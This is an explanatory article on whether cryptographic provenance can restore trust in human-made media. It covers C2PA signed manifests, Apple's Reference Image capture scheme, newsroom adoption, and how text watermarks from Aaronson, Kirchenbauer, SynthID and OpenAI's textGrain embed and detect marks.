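# Can cryptographic provenance restore trust in human-made content at internet scale?

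## What a signature, a watermark and a label can each say

Content provenance is the record of what made a photograph, recording or text, when it was made, and what has happened to it since. Such records matter more now that generative AI produces pictures, voices and prose that look and sound like ordinary ones. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of the field by Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that people can do little better than chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones, and may even find the synthetic faces more trustworthy.

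Camera makers, software firms and publishers attach signed records to files. Many of these records, known publicly as Content Credentials, follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. C2PA (2025) counts more than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals behind the effort. AI companies hide statistical patterns, called watermarks, in what their systems generate. European law has required some form of machine-readable marking since 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

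### Four questions about one photograph

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded high street. The picture goes to her editor, then to a news site, then to social media, where somebody doubts it. That person could be asking whether the file is unchanged, what device or program made it, whether a person created it, or whether what it shows is true.

People often confuse these questions, but their answers can differ. A screenshot of the flood photo is a new file from a different program, but it still shows a real flood. If someone reposts the unaltered original a year later as that morning's news, the file is genuine but the caption is false. An AI company can sign a picture of an invented flood with an accurate record that its image generator made it. Whether a person made something can also be ambiguous, since a traffic camera might have taken the same photo with nobody operating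 it, and anyone can retype a chatbot's paragraph by hand.

Jia and colleagues make similar distinctions and also ask whether the people shown or the owners of the material gave permission. C2PA's explainer states that provenance alone cannot establish whether content is true. It also says that the core standard leaves the identity of the people involved to optional extensions, so the standard itself covers only the file and the device.

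### How a signature works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, called a hash. C2PA uses standard functions such as SHA-256, whose hashes are 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one pixel of the flood picture flips about half of the bits. To find a different file with the same hash, a forger would have to try roughly 2^256 files, a number with 78 digits.

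A hash alone doesn't protect a picture, because anyone who alters the picture can compute a new hash. The camera therefore puts the hash and statements about the capture in a block called a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Software can check the signature with the matching public key, which anyone may have, but producing a valid signature requires the private key. C2PA calls the link between a manifest and the exact bytes of a file a hard binding.

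A signature alone doesn't show whose key made it. A forger can generate a pair of keys in a second and name them after a famous camera maker. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certification authority, that a given public key belongs to a given holder. The web has used certificates this way for decades. C2PA explains that an authority checks that an applicant controls a website's domain name before issuing a certificate for it. Browsers carry a list of the authorities they accept. C2PA keeps a separate list for content. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that this list contains the authorities that issue certificates to conforming products, and that conforming validators, the programs that check manifests, must consult it.

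Docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*, a programmers' reference, lists the three results that C2PA software can return: invalid, valid and trusted. "Valid" means the record is well formed and the cryptography checks out. "Trusted" means the signer's certificate also leads back to an accepted authority. The forger with the home-made camera certificate can get a "valid" result but not a "trusted" one, so if a website shows a green tick for both, its users can't tell the forger from a signer with an accepted certificate.

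Suppose the editor's software reports "trusted". She knows that the bytes in front of her are the bytes somebody signed, and that a listed authority vouches for the signer. She does not yet know that the statements in the manifest were accurate when the camera signed them. That depends on how well the device guards its key and its software. A Microsoft team, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, found that this varies greatly from platform to platform. (Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so the admission carries some weight.)

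A hash matches only if every byte is the same, which is a weakness in practice. Social media sites routinely change the bytes by resizing and recompressing pictures, and many also drop the manifest. A mismatch doesn't show whether a website shrank the photograph or a propagandist added more water to the street.

### Watermarks, fingerprints, labels and detectors

A statistical watermark is a pattern of changes that an encoder makes across a picture. The changes are too small for people to notice, but software with the right key can measure the pattern later. Because the pattern is part of the image, it survives much of the handling that strips a manifest. But detection isn't certain. The software measures how strongly the pattern is present, and somebody has to choose the threshold for a detection. A lower threshold catches more damaged watermarks but also flags more pictures that have none.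 A watermark has little room for data, so it may hold only an identifying number, which a validator can use to look up a manifest in storage. C2PA calls this kind of link a soft binding.

A perceptual fingerprint is computed from a picture without changing it. One simple version shrinks the image to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than the average, which gives 64 bits. A resized copy of the flood photograph yields nearly the same 64 bits, and software can search a database for entries that differ by only a few bits. Services already use more elaborate fingerprints to detect copyrighted video and known images of child abuse. But two quite different pictures can share a fingerprint, and a small edit that reverses a picture's meaning may leave the fingerprint unchanged. C2PA therefore recommends that a person review any record found this way.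 Young and colleagues would use fingerprints in forensic work but not in public verification tools.

A visible label is a word, logo or icon meant for the viewer. It involves no key, so it can't be verified, and anyone can crop one out or paste one in. Young and colleagues point out that this is also true of the Content Credentials icon. But labels reach people who will never open a validator. The European code makes AI providers responsible for machine-readable marks, and those who publish deepfakes and certain texts responsible for visible labels. It supplies an optional icon in three variants. When the Commission tested the icons, users recognised the basic one better with a word such as "modified" beside it, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*.

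The main advantage of an AI detector is that it needs no cooperation from whoever made the file. It is a classifier trained on real and generated media to estimate which kind a new file resembles. Young and colleagues put the accuracy of proprietary detectors at roughly 95% for known generators when nobody is trying to evade detection. For off-the-shelf image detectors, they cite research that found precision below 70% on hard tests. Ordinary handling of a file also makes detectors less reliable. In a comparison compiled by Jia and colleagues, a detector called DRCT scored 89.6% overall but 64.3% on re-digitised images, which are pictures that have been captured again. An older detector, CNNSpot, fell from 74.3% to 43.1%. As detectors improve, people also trust them more when they miss a fake, which Young and colleagues call a paradox.

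### Exact and probabilistic answers

The reliability of a detector's flag, unlike that of a hash match, depends heavily on what share of the pictures checked are synthetic. If a detector is right 95% of the time on both real and synthetic pictures, and 100 of 1,000 pictures are synthetic, it flags 95 synthetic pictures and 45 real ones, so a flagged picture is synthetic about two times in three. If only 10 of the 1,000 are synthetic, the same detector flags nine or ten synthetic pictures and about 50 real ones, so a flagged picture is synthetic about one time in six. On the open internet, nobody knows what the share is. Watermarks and fingerprints have the same problem, though their error rates are usually much lower. For a hash the problem is negligible, because the chance of an accidental match is about one in 2^256.

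Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results that manifest, watermark and fingerprint checks can produce on one file. Twenty justified high confidence. In each of those, either the file carried a valid manifest whose hash matched, or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched. A probabilistic tool can therefore help to find the exact record but cannot replace it.

In the table below, a check "fails" when it turns up a mark or a match that does not hold.

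| Check | Kind of answer | Succeeds | Fails | Finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Exact | These are the bytes that a listed signer signed | The file or record changed after signing, or no listed authority vouches for the signer | No conclusion |
| Statistical watermark | Probabilistic | The picture probably passed through a system that applies this mark | The mark leads to no record, or to the record of a different file: an edited copy, a forged mark or a lookup error | No conclusion: never marked, or the mark is lost |
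| Perceptual fingerprint | Probabilistic | The picture closely resembles one in the database | On inspection, the match is another picture or an altered version | Nobody registered the picture, or editing has disguised it |
| Visible label | Unverified statement | Somebody states that AI was involved | The label contradicts a signed record | No conclusion |
| AI detector | Probabilistic | The picture resembles the generated media in the training data | A low score: a real picture, or an unfamiliar generator | Does not arise; every file gets a score |

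The last column describes most of the internet. Young and colleagues expect all three of their checks to find nothing for most files until C2PA is more common. The C2PA explainer answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust a picture without credentials, then warns against assuming anything from their absence. The warning is logically correct, but people may not follow it in practice. Young and colleagues expect people who often see credentials to become more sceptical of pictures that lack them.

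### Mixed content

Whether a picture is human-made is a matter of degree. The photographer's phone may have merged several frames into one before she saw anything. IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, a vocabulary from the news industry's technical standards body, has a category for that. Its other categories include plain camera capture, human editing with non-generative tools, editing with generative AI, and media made wholly by a generative model. Regulators have to set a threshold somewhere on this scale. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the AI Act's transparency rules count mixed human and machine material as synthetic but exempt minor edits. An AI tool that removes red-eye or a speck of dust from the flood picture need not mark the result, but one that removes a bystander and so changes the meaning must. A chatbot can correct an essay's grammar without marking the text, but must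 mark it after rewriting the style and structure. Officials can also shift the threshold between drafts. The law firm Covington reported that the draft guidelines required a mark for AI translation and the colouring of black-and-white pictures, but the final text of July 2026 exempts both.

Jia and colleagues propose calling a file synthetic only with respect to a particular question. If generative AI replaced the sky in the flood photograph, the picture is still decent evidence of the water's depth but worthless as evidence of the weather. This approach works for a newsroom settling a specific dispute, but is less useful to a reader who wants to know whether a person wrote the poem.

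### Three positions

One camp wants to sign authentic content where it is made, so that honest photographers and publishers can prove that their work is authentic and nobody has to catch every fake. A second wants AI companies to mark the output of their generators, since they control them. The third doubts that people should be examining files at all and would have them judge the source instead, because a signature is only as trustworthy as the signer and readers already know which newspapers they believe.

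The camps disagree about whether an attacker can forge a signed record or remove a watermark, and whether companies and platforms will bother to keep either intact. They also disagree about the risks of signing for a photographer who needs to stay anonymous, and about whether a valid record changes anyone's mind when a politician dismisses a true recording as fake. Cryptography can't settle whether a mark of human origin keeps any value once imitation is easy.

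## The case for signing authentic content where it is made

The idea of signing pictures at capture is older than generative AI. About fifteen years ago, many people dismissed real footage from Syria and elsewhere as fake. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, responded by building capture tools with the Guardian Project, a group of software developers. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Sam Gregory (2026) recalls that he and his WITNESS colleagues wanted an "Eyewitness Mode" on every camera. They took the idea to large technology companies, including Apple in about 2016, but he says they were too early.

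These activists had real footage that other people called fake. Better fake detection would not have helped them much, since a detector could only have shown a doubter that the footage was probably real.

News organisations reached the same idea for a different reason. The Japanese journalist 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, traces C2PA to Project Origin, which began about six years ago as fake photographs and videos eroded trust in news pictures. People originally expected signatures to help expose the fakes. Now that generated pictures no longer have obvious flaws, he writes, the question is instead how to sign what is real.

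### Why start with the real pictures?

Better image generators don't weaken a signature check, because the check doesn't depend on how a picture looks. A flawless fake of a flooded high street fails just as a clumsy one does, because neither has a signature from an accepted key. Detectors do depend on how a picture looks, so they have to be updated as generators improve.

A forger without the key could produce that signature only by breaking the signature scheme. The best known attacks on the schemes in common use take about 2^128 operations on ordinary computers. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need about ten trillion years.

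Forgers can try to get around signing by extracting a key from a camera, feeding the camera false pixels, or tricking an authority into certifying them. Some attempts have worked, and Nikon had to revoke certificates in 2025 after a flaw was found in one of its cameras. But such an attack usually compromises one device or one manufacturer, and revocation can limit the damage. By contrast, a new image generator can undermine every detector in use on the day it is released.

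Signing is also voluntary, and C2PA describes its system as opt-in. A photographer who expects people to doubt her work can sign it without waiting for AI companies to act, let alone the anonymous people who modify free models. People can still publish unsigned pictures without permission.

The same freedom limits what signing can achieve. A forger without a key can publish a fake unsigned, and it will fool anyone who doesn't ask for a signature. Signing will protect casual viewers only if signatures become so common that people notice a missing one, but it can help an honest photographer answer doubters long before then. WITNESS wanted proof to show doubters, and a single signed photograph can be enough for that.

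### One photograph's route through C2PA

Suppose the photographer in the flooded high street has a camera that follows the C2PA standard. When she presses the shutter, the camera writes a set of statements, which the standard calls assertions. C2PA lists 20 standard kinds and lets companies define their own. The set must include the hard binding and a record of actions, in this case that the camera created the picture. The camera can also add details such as the time, place and lens settings.

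The camera then computes a hash of each assertion, lists these hashes in a structure called the claim, and signs the claim with its private key. If H is the hash function and a1, a2, a3 are the assertions, the claim contains H(a1), H(a2) and H(a3). One of those assertions, the hard binding, itself contains H(picture). A single short signature therefore covers everything:

- If someone changes the recorded time, the hash of that assertion no longer matches the claim.
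- If he then corrects the claim, the signature fails.
- If he retouches the water, the hard binding fails.

The manifest usually sits inside the file it has to match, and a hash can't cover itself, so for an ordinary image the camera leaves the manifest's bytes out of the calculation. C2PA defines five types of hard binding, partly because some formats consist of several files and partly because some devices can't hold a whole file in memory.

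The signature also needs a reliable date, because signing certificates expire. The camera can request a time stamp from an outside service, called a time-stamping authority, which certifies that the picture and its manifest existed at a given moment. A validator can then confirm that the certificate was still valid then. C2PA also recommends storing evidence that nobody had revoked the certificate. Both steps need an internet connection, which the photographer may not have in a flooded town. She can do both later, but she must get the time stamp before the certificate expires.

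At the newspaper, the editor crops the picture and lightens the shadows. This changes the file's bytes, so the camera's hard binding no longer matches, and her software can't sign the new version as the camera. Instead, it checks the camera's manifest against the original file, records the result and writes a second manifest for the edited version. The second manifest lists both edits, has its own hard binding and is signed with the editing software's key.

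The second manifest also includes the original photograph, with its manifest, as an "ingredient". C2PA has three kinds of ingredient. The original is a parent, because the edited picture was made from it. If the editor pasted in a small map, the map would be a component. If she asked an AI tool to extend the sky, her prompt could be included as an input. The newspaper's publishing system can then add a third manifest in the same way to record publication, signed under the newspaper's own certificate.

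A reader who doubts the picture can upload it to a public checking site. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains that the site shows who signed the file, when and with what tool. The reader should also look for any mention of AI. (The guidance advises users to treat files without credentials "cautiously", which is hard to square with C2PA's warning elsewhere against assuming anything from their absence.)

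The validator can recompute the hash of the published file and check both the newest signature and the camera's signature on the first manifest. But it can't recompute the hash of the original photograph, because the reader has only the cropped version. Unless the newspaper supplies the original, she has to rely on the editing software's record that the original matched, so the edit history is only as reliable as the least reliable program that contributed to it.

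C2PA also allows for gaps in the record. If a program changes the picture without updating the record, a later signer can attach a new manifest, and the reader then has to trust that signer. A newspaper can use this to sign a passer-by's phone picture that arrived with no record. The reader then has the newspaper's word for the picture and a guarantee that it hasn't changed since the newspaper signed it.

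### What the conformance programme adds

The C2PA standard specifies what a manifest must contain and how software should read it, but not how a manufacturer should build the camera. One company could store the signing key in a tamper-resistant chip and another in an ordinary file, and both could produce well-formed manifests.

C2PA launched its conformance programme on 4 June 2025 to deal with this. It covers validators, certification authorities and products that create manifests. Each applicant signs a legal agreement and supplies evidence that it meets the requirements, and C2PA publishes a list of those that pass. According to C2PA, 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026, more than 120 further companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Other companies can still say their products follow the standard, but buyers then have to test the products themselves.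 C2PA suggests asking, for example, whether credentials appear automatically or only after somebody turns on a setting.

The programme also grades product security. C2PA derived security objectives from a list of known threats and set requirements for meeting them at different levels. The requirements cover the signing key, the environment that creates the manifest, and the content and assertions as they pass through the device. Before issuing a certificate, an authority reviews the product's design and evidence of its current state. According to C2PA, the authority then records the security level in the certificate.

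A picture desk could use these levels to accept breaking-news photographs only from devices at a high level. An ordinary reader is less likely to benefit, because two signers at different levels can both count as "trusted", and the reader would have to know that levels exist and look for them.

The programme now reaches beyond professional equipment to phones such as Google's Pixel 10. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* credits the Pixel 10 with bringing C2PA credentials to millions of people. When the phone launched in 2025, Google said that its camera app had reached Assurance Level 2, then the highest in the programme. The phone signs photographs from that app by default, keeps its signing keys in secure hardware and uses a new key for each picture. Its owner doesn't have to know anything about provenance, whereas WITNESS's early tools depended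 on people who had already decided that they needed proof.

Signing has spread more slowly in video. 小寺 reports that Sony's PXW-Z300, released in 2025, was the first camcorder to support C2PA, and that the company has since extended video signing to some of its mirrorless and cinema cameras. Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication* describes how Sony has also added 3D depth data to the signed record of a photograph, which can help distinguish a real street from a flat screen showing a picture of one.

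### Why Apple rejected signing after processing

In September 2026, Apple introduced Apple Reference Image on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max instead of adopting C2PA's approach for its own camera. Its security and camera teams explained the decision in a paper (Apple, 2026).

Apple objects that earlier systems signed a picture only after the phone had finished processing it. A camera sensor doesn't produce a viewable picture. Each point on a typical sensor measures only one colour, and software has to estimate the other two from neighbouring points, a step called demosaicing. The phone then corrects for the lens, adjusts the tones and compresses the result. Apple identifies two ways an attacker can get a genuine signature on a false picture when signing comes last. The attacker can feed false pixel data into the connection between the sensor and the rest of the phone, or take over the operating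 system and change the picture before it reaches the signing step.

Apple similarly complains that a failure anywhere in the chain of edits can compromise the record in a way viewers can't detect. This applies to the cropped flood photograph, because the reader has to trust what the editing software recorded about the original.

Apple's approach was to sign the raw data in the sensor and then process it on servers whose software outsiders can inspect. Signing the raw data alone wouldn't be enough, because viewers would still have to trust whoever turned it into a picture.

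Apple also objects that C2PA can tie a picture to a public identity, which may endanger a photographer. This objection is weaker as a criticism of the standard, because its core leaves out personal identity. The Pixel also uses single-use keys to prevent people from linking one picture to another.

### How Apple Reference Image works

When the sensor first starts up on the production line, it generates its own key pair, and the private key never leaves the sensor. Gregory explains that Apple certifies only the public key. The phone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, also has a key. Apple records which sensor and which Secure Enclave belong together, so that nobody can later pass off a sensor from one phone as part of another.

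The photographer first switches the camera to Reference mode. The sensor restarts in a restricted state in which its own firmware can't modify the pixels. When she takes the picture, the sensor signs the raw data before the operating system receives it. The Secure Enclave signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the digital zoom and focal length, but these can't alter the pixels.

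A phone's owner can set its clock to any date, so the phone uses signed time tokens from Apple to establish when a picture was taken. It fetches a new token every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs this token together with the picture, which must therefore be more recent than the token. After the capture, the phone requests a second token for the picture. Apple's service can only stamp a picture that already exists, so the capture must have happened between the times of the two tokens.

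Suppose the phone fetched a token at 14:00, the photographer took the flood picture at 14:07, and the second token arrived at 14:08. Apple can then guarantee that she took it within those eight minutes. If the flood had knocked out the network from nine in the morning until six in the evening, the window would be nine hours long. That might still be narrow enough to refute someone who says the picture shows last year's flood. When Apple can't verify the first token, it uses 31 March 2026 as the earliest possible date, because the feature didn't exist before then, according to *«Apple Reference Image»* (Rechsteiner, 2026).

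The phone now holds what Apple calls a secure digital negative, a file containing the raw pixels, the camera details and the time bounds, with their signatures. The file uses DNG, a common format for raw photographs. The photographer can keep it indefinitely or pass it on undeveloped.

She can also develop the negative. The phone then sends it to Private Cloud Compute, a set of Apple servers designed so that even Apple's staff can't see the data on them. The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave come from the same phone. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) reports that they also check that approved software handled the picture. A neural network scores how closely the raw data resemble the output of a real Apple sensor. After these checks, the servers produce a JPEG through demosaicing, tone adjustment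 and compression. Apple makes the code available for inspection and records each version in use in a tamper-evident public log, so an expert can check that the development step adds and removes nothing.

Finally, Apple's signing service signs the finished picture with a combination of RSA-3072, a long-established scheme that a large quantum computer could break, and ML-DSA-87, a newer one designed to withstand such a machine. Every reference image has the same Apple signature instead of one from the individual phone, which prevents outsiders from linking a photographer's pictures to each other. The negative then moves to the deleted photos, and the phone erases it after 30 days unless the photographer recovers it.

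The photographer ends up with her normal photograph, which she can edit as she likes, and the reference image, which nobody can change without breaking the signature. If she removes a bystander from the photograph, he still appears in the reference image. Anyone with both pictures can compare them instead of trusting a list of edits.

Apple has also prepared for failure and can revoke a single picture or every picture from one sensor. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "No security system is perfect". Apple can use the running scores to tell when one phone's pictures drift too far from what an Apple sensor should physically produce, and then withdraw them all.

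Gregory considers this the most reliable method of capture so far. He discloses that Apple briefed him before the launch, but he has also worked on C2PA's analysis of possible harms, so he knows both systems. He notes that the scoring is probabilistic and that Apple keeps its workings private to avoid helping attackers. This slightly complicates the claim that signatures give exact answers, because although the check on a finished reference image is exact, the decision to sign the picture, or to revoke it later, can depend on a model's estimate. Gregory adds that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether the scoring looks for photographs of screens.

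Apple's approach also concentrates trust. C2PA has many signers, several certificate authorities and a public standard that any company can implement. For a reference image, Apple alone makes the sensor, certifies its key, runs the servers, signs the result and decides what to revoke. Outsiders can inspect the server software, but they can't replace Apple in any of these roles.

The feature is also limited to still photographs from the main camera of two expensive phones, and the photographer must have turned it on in advance. In its launch announcement, Apple (2026) said that the feature would not be available in China at first because of regulatory requirements. Users in the European Union could develop and view reference images but not take them. Viewing one requires Apple's latest operating systems, though other developers can add viewing to their apps for those systems. C2PA, by contrast,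 covers video, audio, PDF documents and live streams, and its record can stay with a picture through a dozen programs.

The two designs suit different disputes. If somebody accuses the photographer of inventing the flood, a reference image gives her a stronger answer than an ordinary C2PA manifest, because far less software processes the image before it is signed. Only C2PA gives a picture editor a history of what an agency did to a photograph before selling it. Rechsteiner notes that a reference image will probably look duller than a normal iPhone photograph because it receives only basic processing. A newspaper might well publish the normal photograph and keep the reference image in case of a complaint.

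### What newsrooms have done with it

Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes prototypes for signing photographs at capture, developed between 2020 and 2026 with partners including Reuters, Canon and Leica. The aim was to give each photograph a "birth certificate", because pictures often circulate years later with no sign of who took them or where. In September 2026, Reuters and Sony presented a system for near-live video. The partners say it maintains a chain of authenticity through editing, packaging and distribution (Priestley, 2026, *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS*).

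The French news agency AFP first tested C2PA during the 2024 US presidential election. In a second trial, it is working with Dalet, a media software company, to build the standard into the encoding and distribution of news video, so that broadcasters receive footage they can verify. *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ* (久遠, 2026) reports that this trial should be ready in the first quarter of 2027. The first trial evidently persuaded AFP to continue, but its use of C2PA for video is still at the trial stage. An AFP executive also wants to watermark all content, whether or not AI made it, which goes further than European law requires.

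The Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union hosted the Media Provenance Summit in Tokyo on 13 October 2026, where broadcasters compared their progress. One case was Ukraine's public broadcaster, which faces AI-made disinformation in wartime. WITNESS met a similar problem in Syria, but convincing fakes are now easy to make, so a false accusation of fakery sounds more plausible.

The broadcasters want a record that runs "glass to glass", from the camera lens to the viewer's screen. 小寺 finds that still photographs are the furthest along. More and more of the photographs reaching broadcasters have C2PA data, and the system is beginning to work in practice. Support for video has gaps at almost every later stage. Adobe Premiere supports the standard, but the specialist programs that many newsrooms use to edit news do not. Asset managers, video servers and encoders would also need to support it.

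He lists five tasks for a broadcaster:

1. Sign at capture.
2. Use the organisation's own identity.
3. Check what the content management system preserves.
4. Write C2PA support into contracts with suppliers.
5. Measure how many credentials survive the journey through the building.

The other four tasks depend on the fifth, since a single old server can strip the record from everything that passes through it. Even a broadcaster that completed all five would face another obstacle in Japan. The broadcast signal there can't yet carry C2PA data, so a clip can stay signed from the camera to the transmitter and still reach the television without its record.

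## The case for marking what machines make

Signing at the source leaves most of the work to honest people. Photographers need new cameras and broadcasters have to replace servers that strip the provenance record, while the companies whose systems make synthetic pictures can carry on as before. The second camp would have those companies mark the images they generate. When OpenAI began watermarking its generated images in May 2026, the change covered everyone who used its image tools, and none of them had to buy or learn anything.

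A few companies produce much of the synthetic material that an ordinary person sees, so marking it involves far fewer parties than marking what millions of people write and photograph. Marking also places little burden on those companies. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark in text from Claude, the company's AI model, adds no extra output and has a negligible effect on speed. The European Union's rule-makers accept the same reasoning. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) compares their marking rule to a written exam in which the machine has to show its work. According to Anthropic, around 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice.

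The companies could have started sooner. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, worked out a way to watermark text in 2022. The Decoder (2024) reported that OpenAI had a working detector but had not released it. OpenAI and Anthropic both give EU law as their reason for marking text now. This supports the case for a legal duty, but it also makes the companies lukewarm advocates of marking text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

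### Hiding a mark in the choice of words

Software can hide a watermark in an image by changing pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Letters can't be changed slightly, so text watermarks usually rely on the randomness in how a language model writes.

A model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one at random. In an example from Raschka (2026), the text so far is "The weather today is cold and". The model gives "grey" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30%, "gloomy" 15% and "cloudy" 5%.

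A watermarking program makes this draw with numbers that look random but are computed from a secret key and the last few words. Anyone with the key can recompute them later. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players would notice no difference, but someone with a list of all the moves could work out that the rolls came from pi.

The rule that Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, proposed is short. For each candidate token, the program computes a number r between 0 and 1 from the key. If the model gave that token the probability p, the program computes r^(1/p), and it picks the token with the largest result. Suppose the key gives these values for the weather sentence:

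| Word | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The program writes "gloomy". After different words, the key would give different numbers, and "grey" would score highest half the time, matching the probability the model gave it. The chance that a token's score, r^(1/p), falls below some value x is x^p. The chance that all the rival tokens score below x is x^(1−p), because their probabilities add up to 1−p. The chance that the token scores highest is therefore the integral of p·x^(p−1)·x^(1−p) from 0 to 1. The powers of x cancel, which leaves p.

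To test a text, a detector recomputes r for each token in it and adds up −ln(1−r) to get a score. It needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the model. In human writing the tokens are unrelated to the key, so each adds 1 on average. In marked text the tokens tend to have high values of r, so they add more. A token that the model gave a 50% probability adds 1.5 on average, and one with a 10% probability adds about 2.9. Two hundred tokens of human writing should score about 200, give or take 14. Two hundred marked tokens would score about 300 if each had a probability of 50%.

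The rule needs some randomness for the key to replace. Aaronson's later talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, specifies a model running at a "nonzero temperature", which means it doesn't always pick the most probable token. One drawback of the rule is that the same prompt tends to produce the same answer, because the key determines every choice.

### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a scheme whose test is easier to follow. Before each token, software uses the key and the preceding text to split the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens more likely. In one of the paper's examples, it adds 2 to the model's raw score for each green token, which multiplies the odds of a green choice by about 7.4. If "grey" and "cloudy" were green in the weather sentence, the chance of a green word would rise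 from 55% to about 90%. Unlike Aaronson's rule, this scheme changes the model's probabilities, so a strong watermark can make the writing worse.

A detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. Someone who has never seen the lists will hit green tokens only by chance. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, T the number of tokens and G the number of green ones, the test statistic is

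z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token passage contains 128 green tokens. Chance would give 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is 28/7.1, or about 4.

A passage of 25 tokens with the same green share, 64%, has 16 green tokens, where chance would give 12.5. The standard deviation is 2.5, so z is only 1.4, and about one human passage in nine would have at least that many green tokens by chance. At a constant green share, z grows with the square root of the length, so quadrupling the text doubles z. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report detection from as few as 25 tokens, but with half the vocabulary green, 23 of the 25 would have to be green to reach z = 4.

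On the usual bell curve, unmarked text exceeds a threshold of z = 4 about once in 31,600 tries. A teacher checking 30 essays is therefore very unlikely to flag one wrongly, but a platform that tested a billion human texts would wrongly flag about 32,000. According to The Decoder, OpenAI noted in 2024 that even a low error rate per text adds up over large volumes. Raising the threshold to z = 6 would reduce the expected false flags to about one in a billion, but a passage with a green share of 64% would then need about 460 tokens to reach the threshold, instead of about 200.

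### The tournament behind Claude's watermark

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for images, audio, video and text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, the company's 2024 paper in *Nature*, describes the text version, SynthID-Text. Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude.

SynthID-Text chooses each token by a knockout tournament. With three rounds, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats. It also uses the key and the recent text to give every word a 0 or a 1 for each round. Candidates are paired, and the one with the higher number for that round advances. Ties are broken at random. In Raschka's example, "grey" has the numbers 1, 0, 1 and "overcast" has 0, 1, 0, so "grey" would beat "overcast" in the first round and lose to it in the second.

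In practice, SynthID Text doesn't have to play the matches one by one. Google describes it as a "logits processor", a program that adjusts the model's scores before the draw. If the words with a 1 in a given round have a total probability of q, that round multiplies each of their probabilities by 2 − q and every other word's probability by 1 − q. Applying this three times to the weather sentence gives the last column below.

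| Word | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 82% |
| overcast | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8% |
| gloomy | 15% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8% |
| cloudy | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

"Grey" gains a lot here, but after other words the key would give it different numbers and it might lose. Averaged over all the possible numbers, every candidate in the draw has the same chance of winning, so each word comes out with the probability the model assigned it. This is also why the watermark can't make Claude write something strange. Anthropic gives the example of "nubilous", an obscure word for overcast, which Claude is so unlikely to generate that it would almost never enter the tournament.

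The detector looks up the numbers for every token in a text. Human writing should average about 0.5, and marked text should average more.

Google DeepMind also tested whether the watermark made the writing worse. It served a watermarked version of Gemini to some users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the unmarked version. It found no statistically significant difference in the ratings, and people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. These tests are good evidence about ordinary chat, where many wordings are acceptable.

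### OpenAI's compromise

OpenAI built its own text watermark, textGrain, because it wanted more control over how varied the answers to one prompt are. OpenAI explains that at each step the software makes several adjusted sets of probabilities, which average out to the model's original ones. The key determines which set the software uses, and the model then makes a fresh random choice from it.

For the weather sentence, one set might give "grey" 70% and "overcast" 10%, and another might give "grey" 30% and "overcast" 50%. The two sets average to the original 50% and 30%. Over a long passage, the words the key favoured appear more often than they would by chance, but two people who type the same prompt can still get different answers.

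This variety makes textGrain's mark harder to detect. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, compared the theoretical limits on detecting textGrain and Aaronson's scheme as texts get longer and more predictable. They measured predictability by the chance that the next token isn't the one the model rates most likely. In principle, a detector can find the mark in an unedited text of n tokens if that chance is well above 1/n for Aaronson's scheme, or well above 1/√n for textGrain. For 10,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, those limits are about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

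Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace textGrain's weakness to its use of a fixed number of probability sets, not to the extra randomness itself. They built a toy scheme that keeps just as much randomness and still works where textGrain fails. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, textGrain matched or beat SynthID's text watermark.

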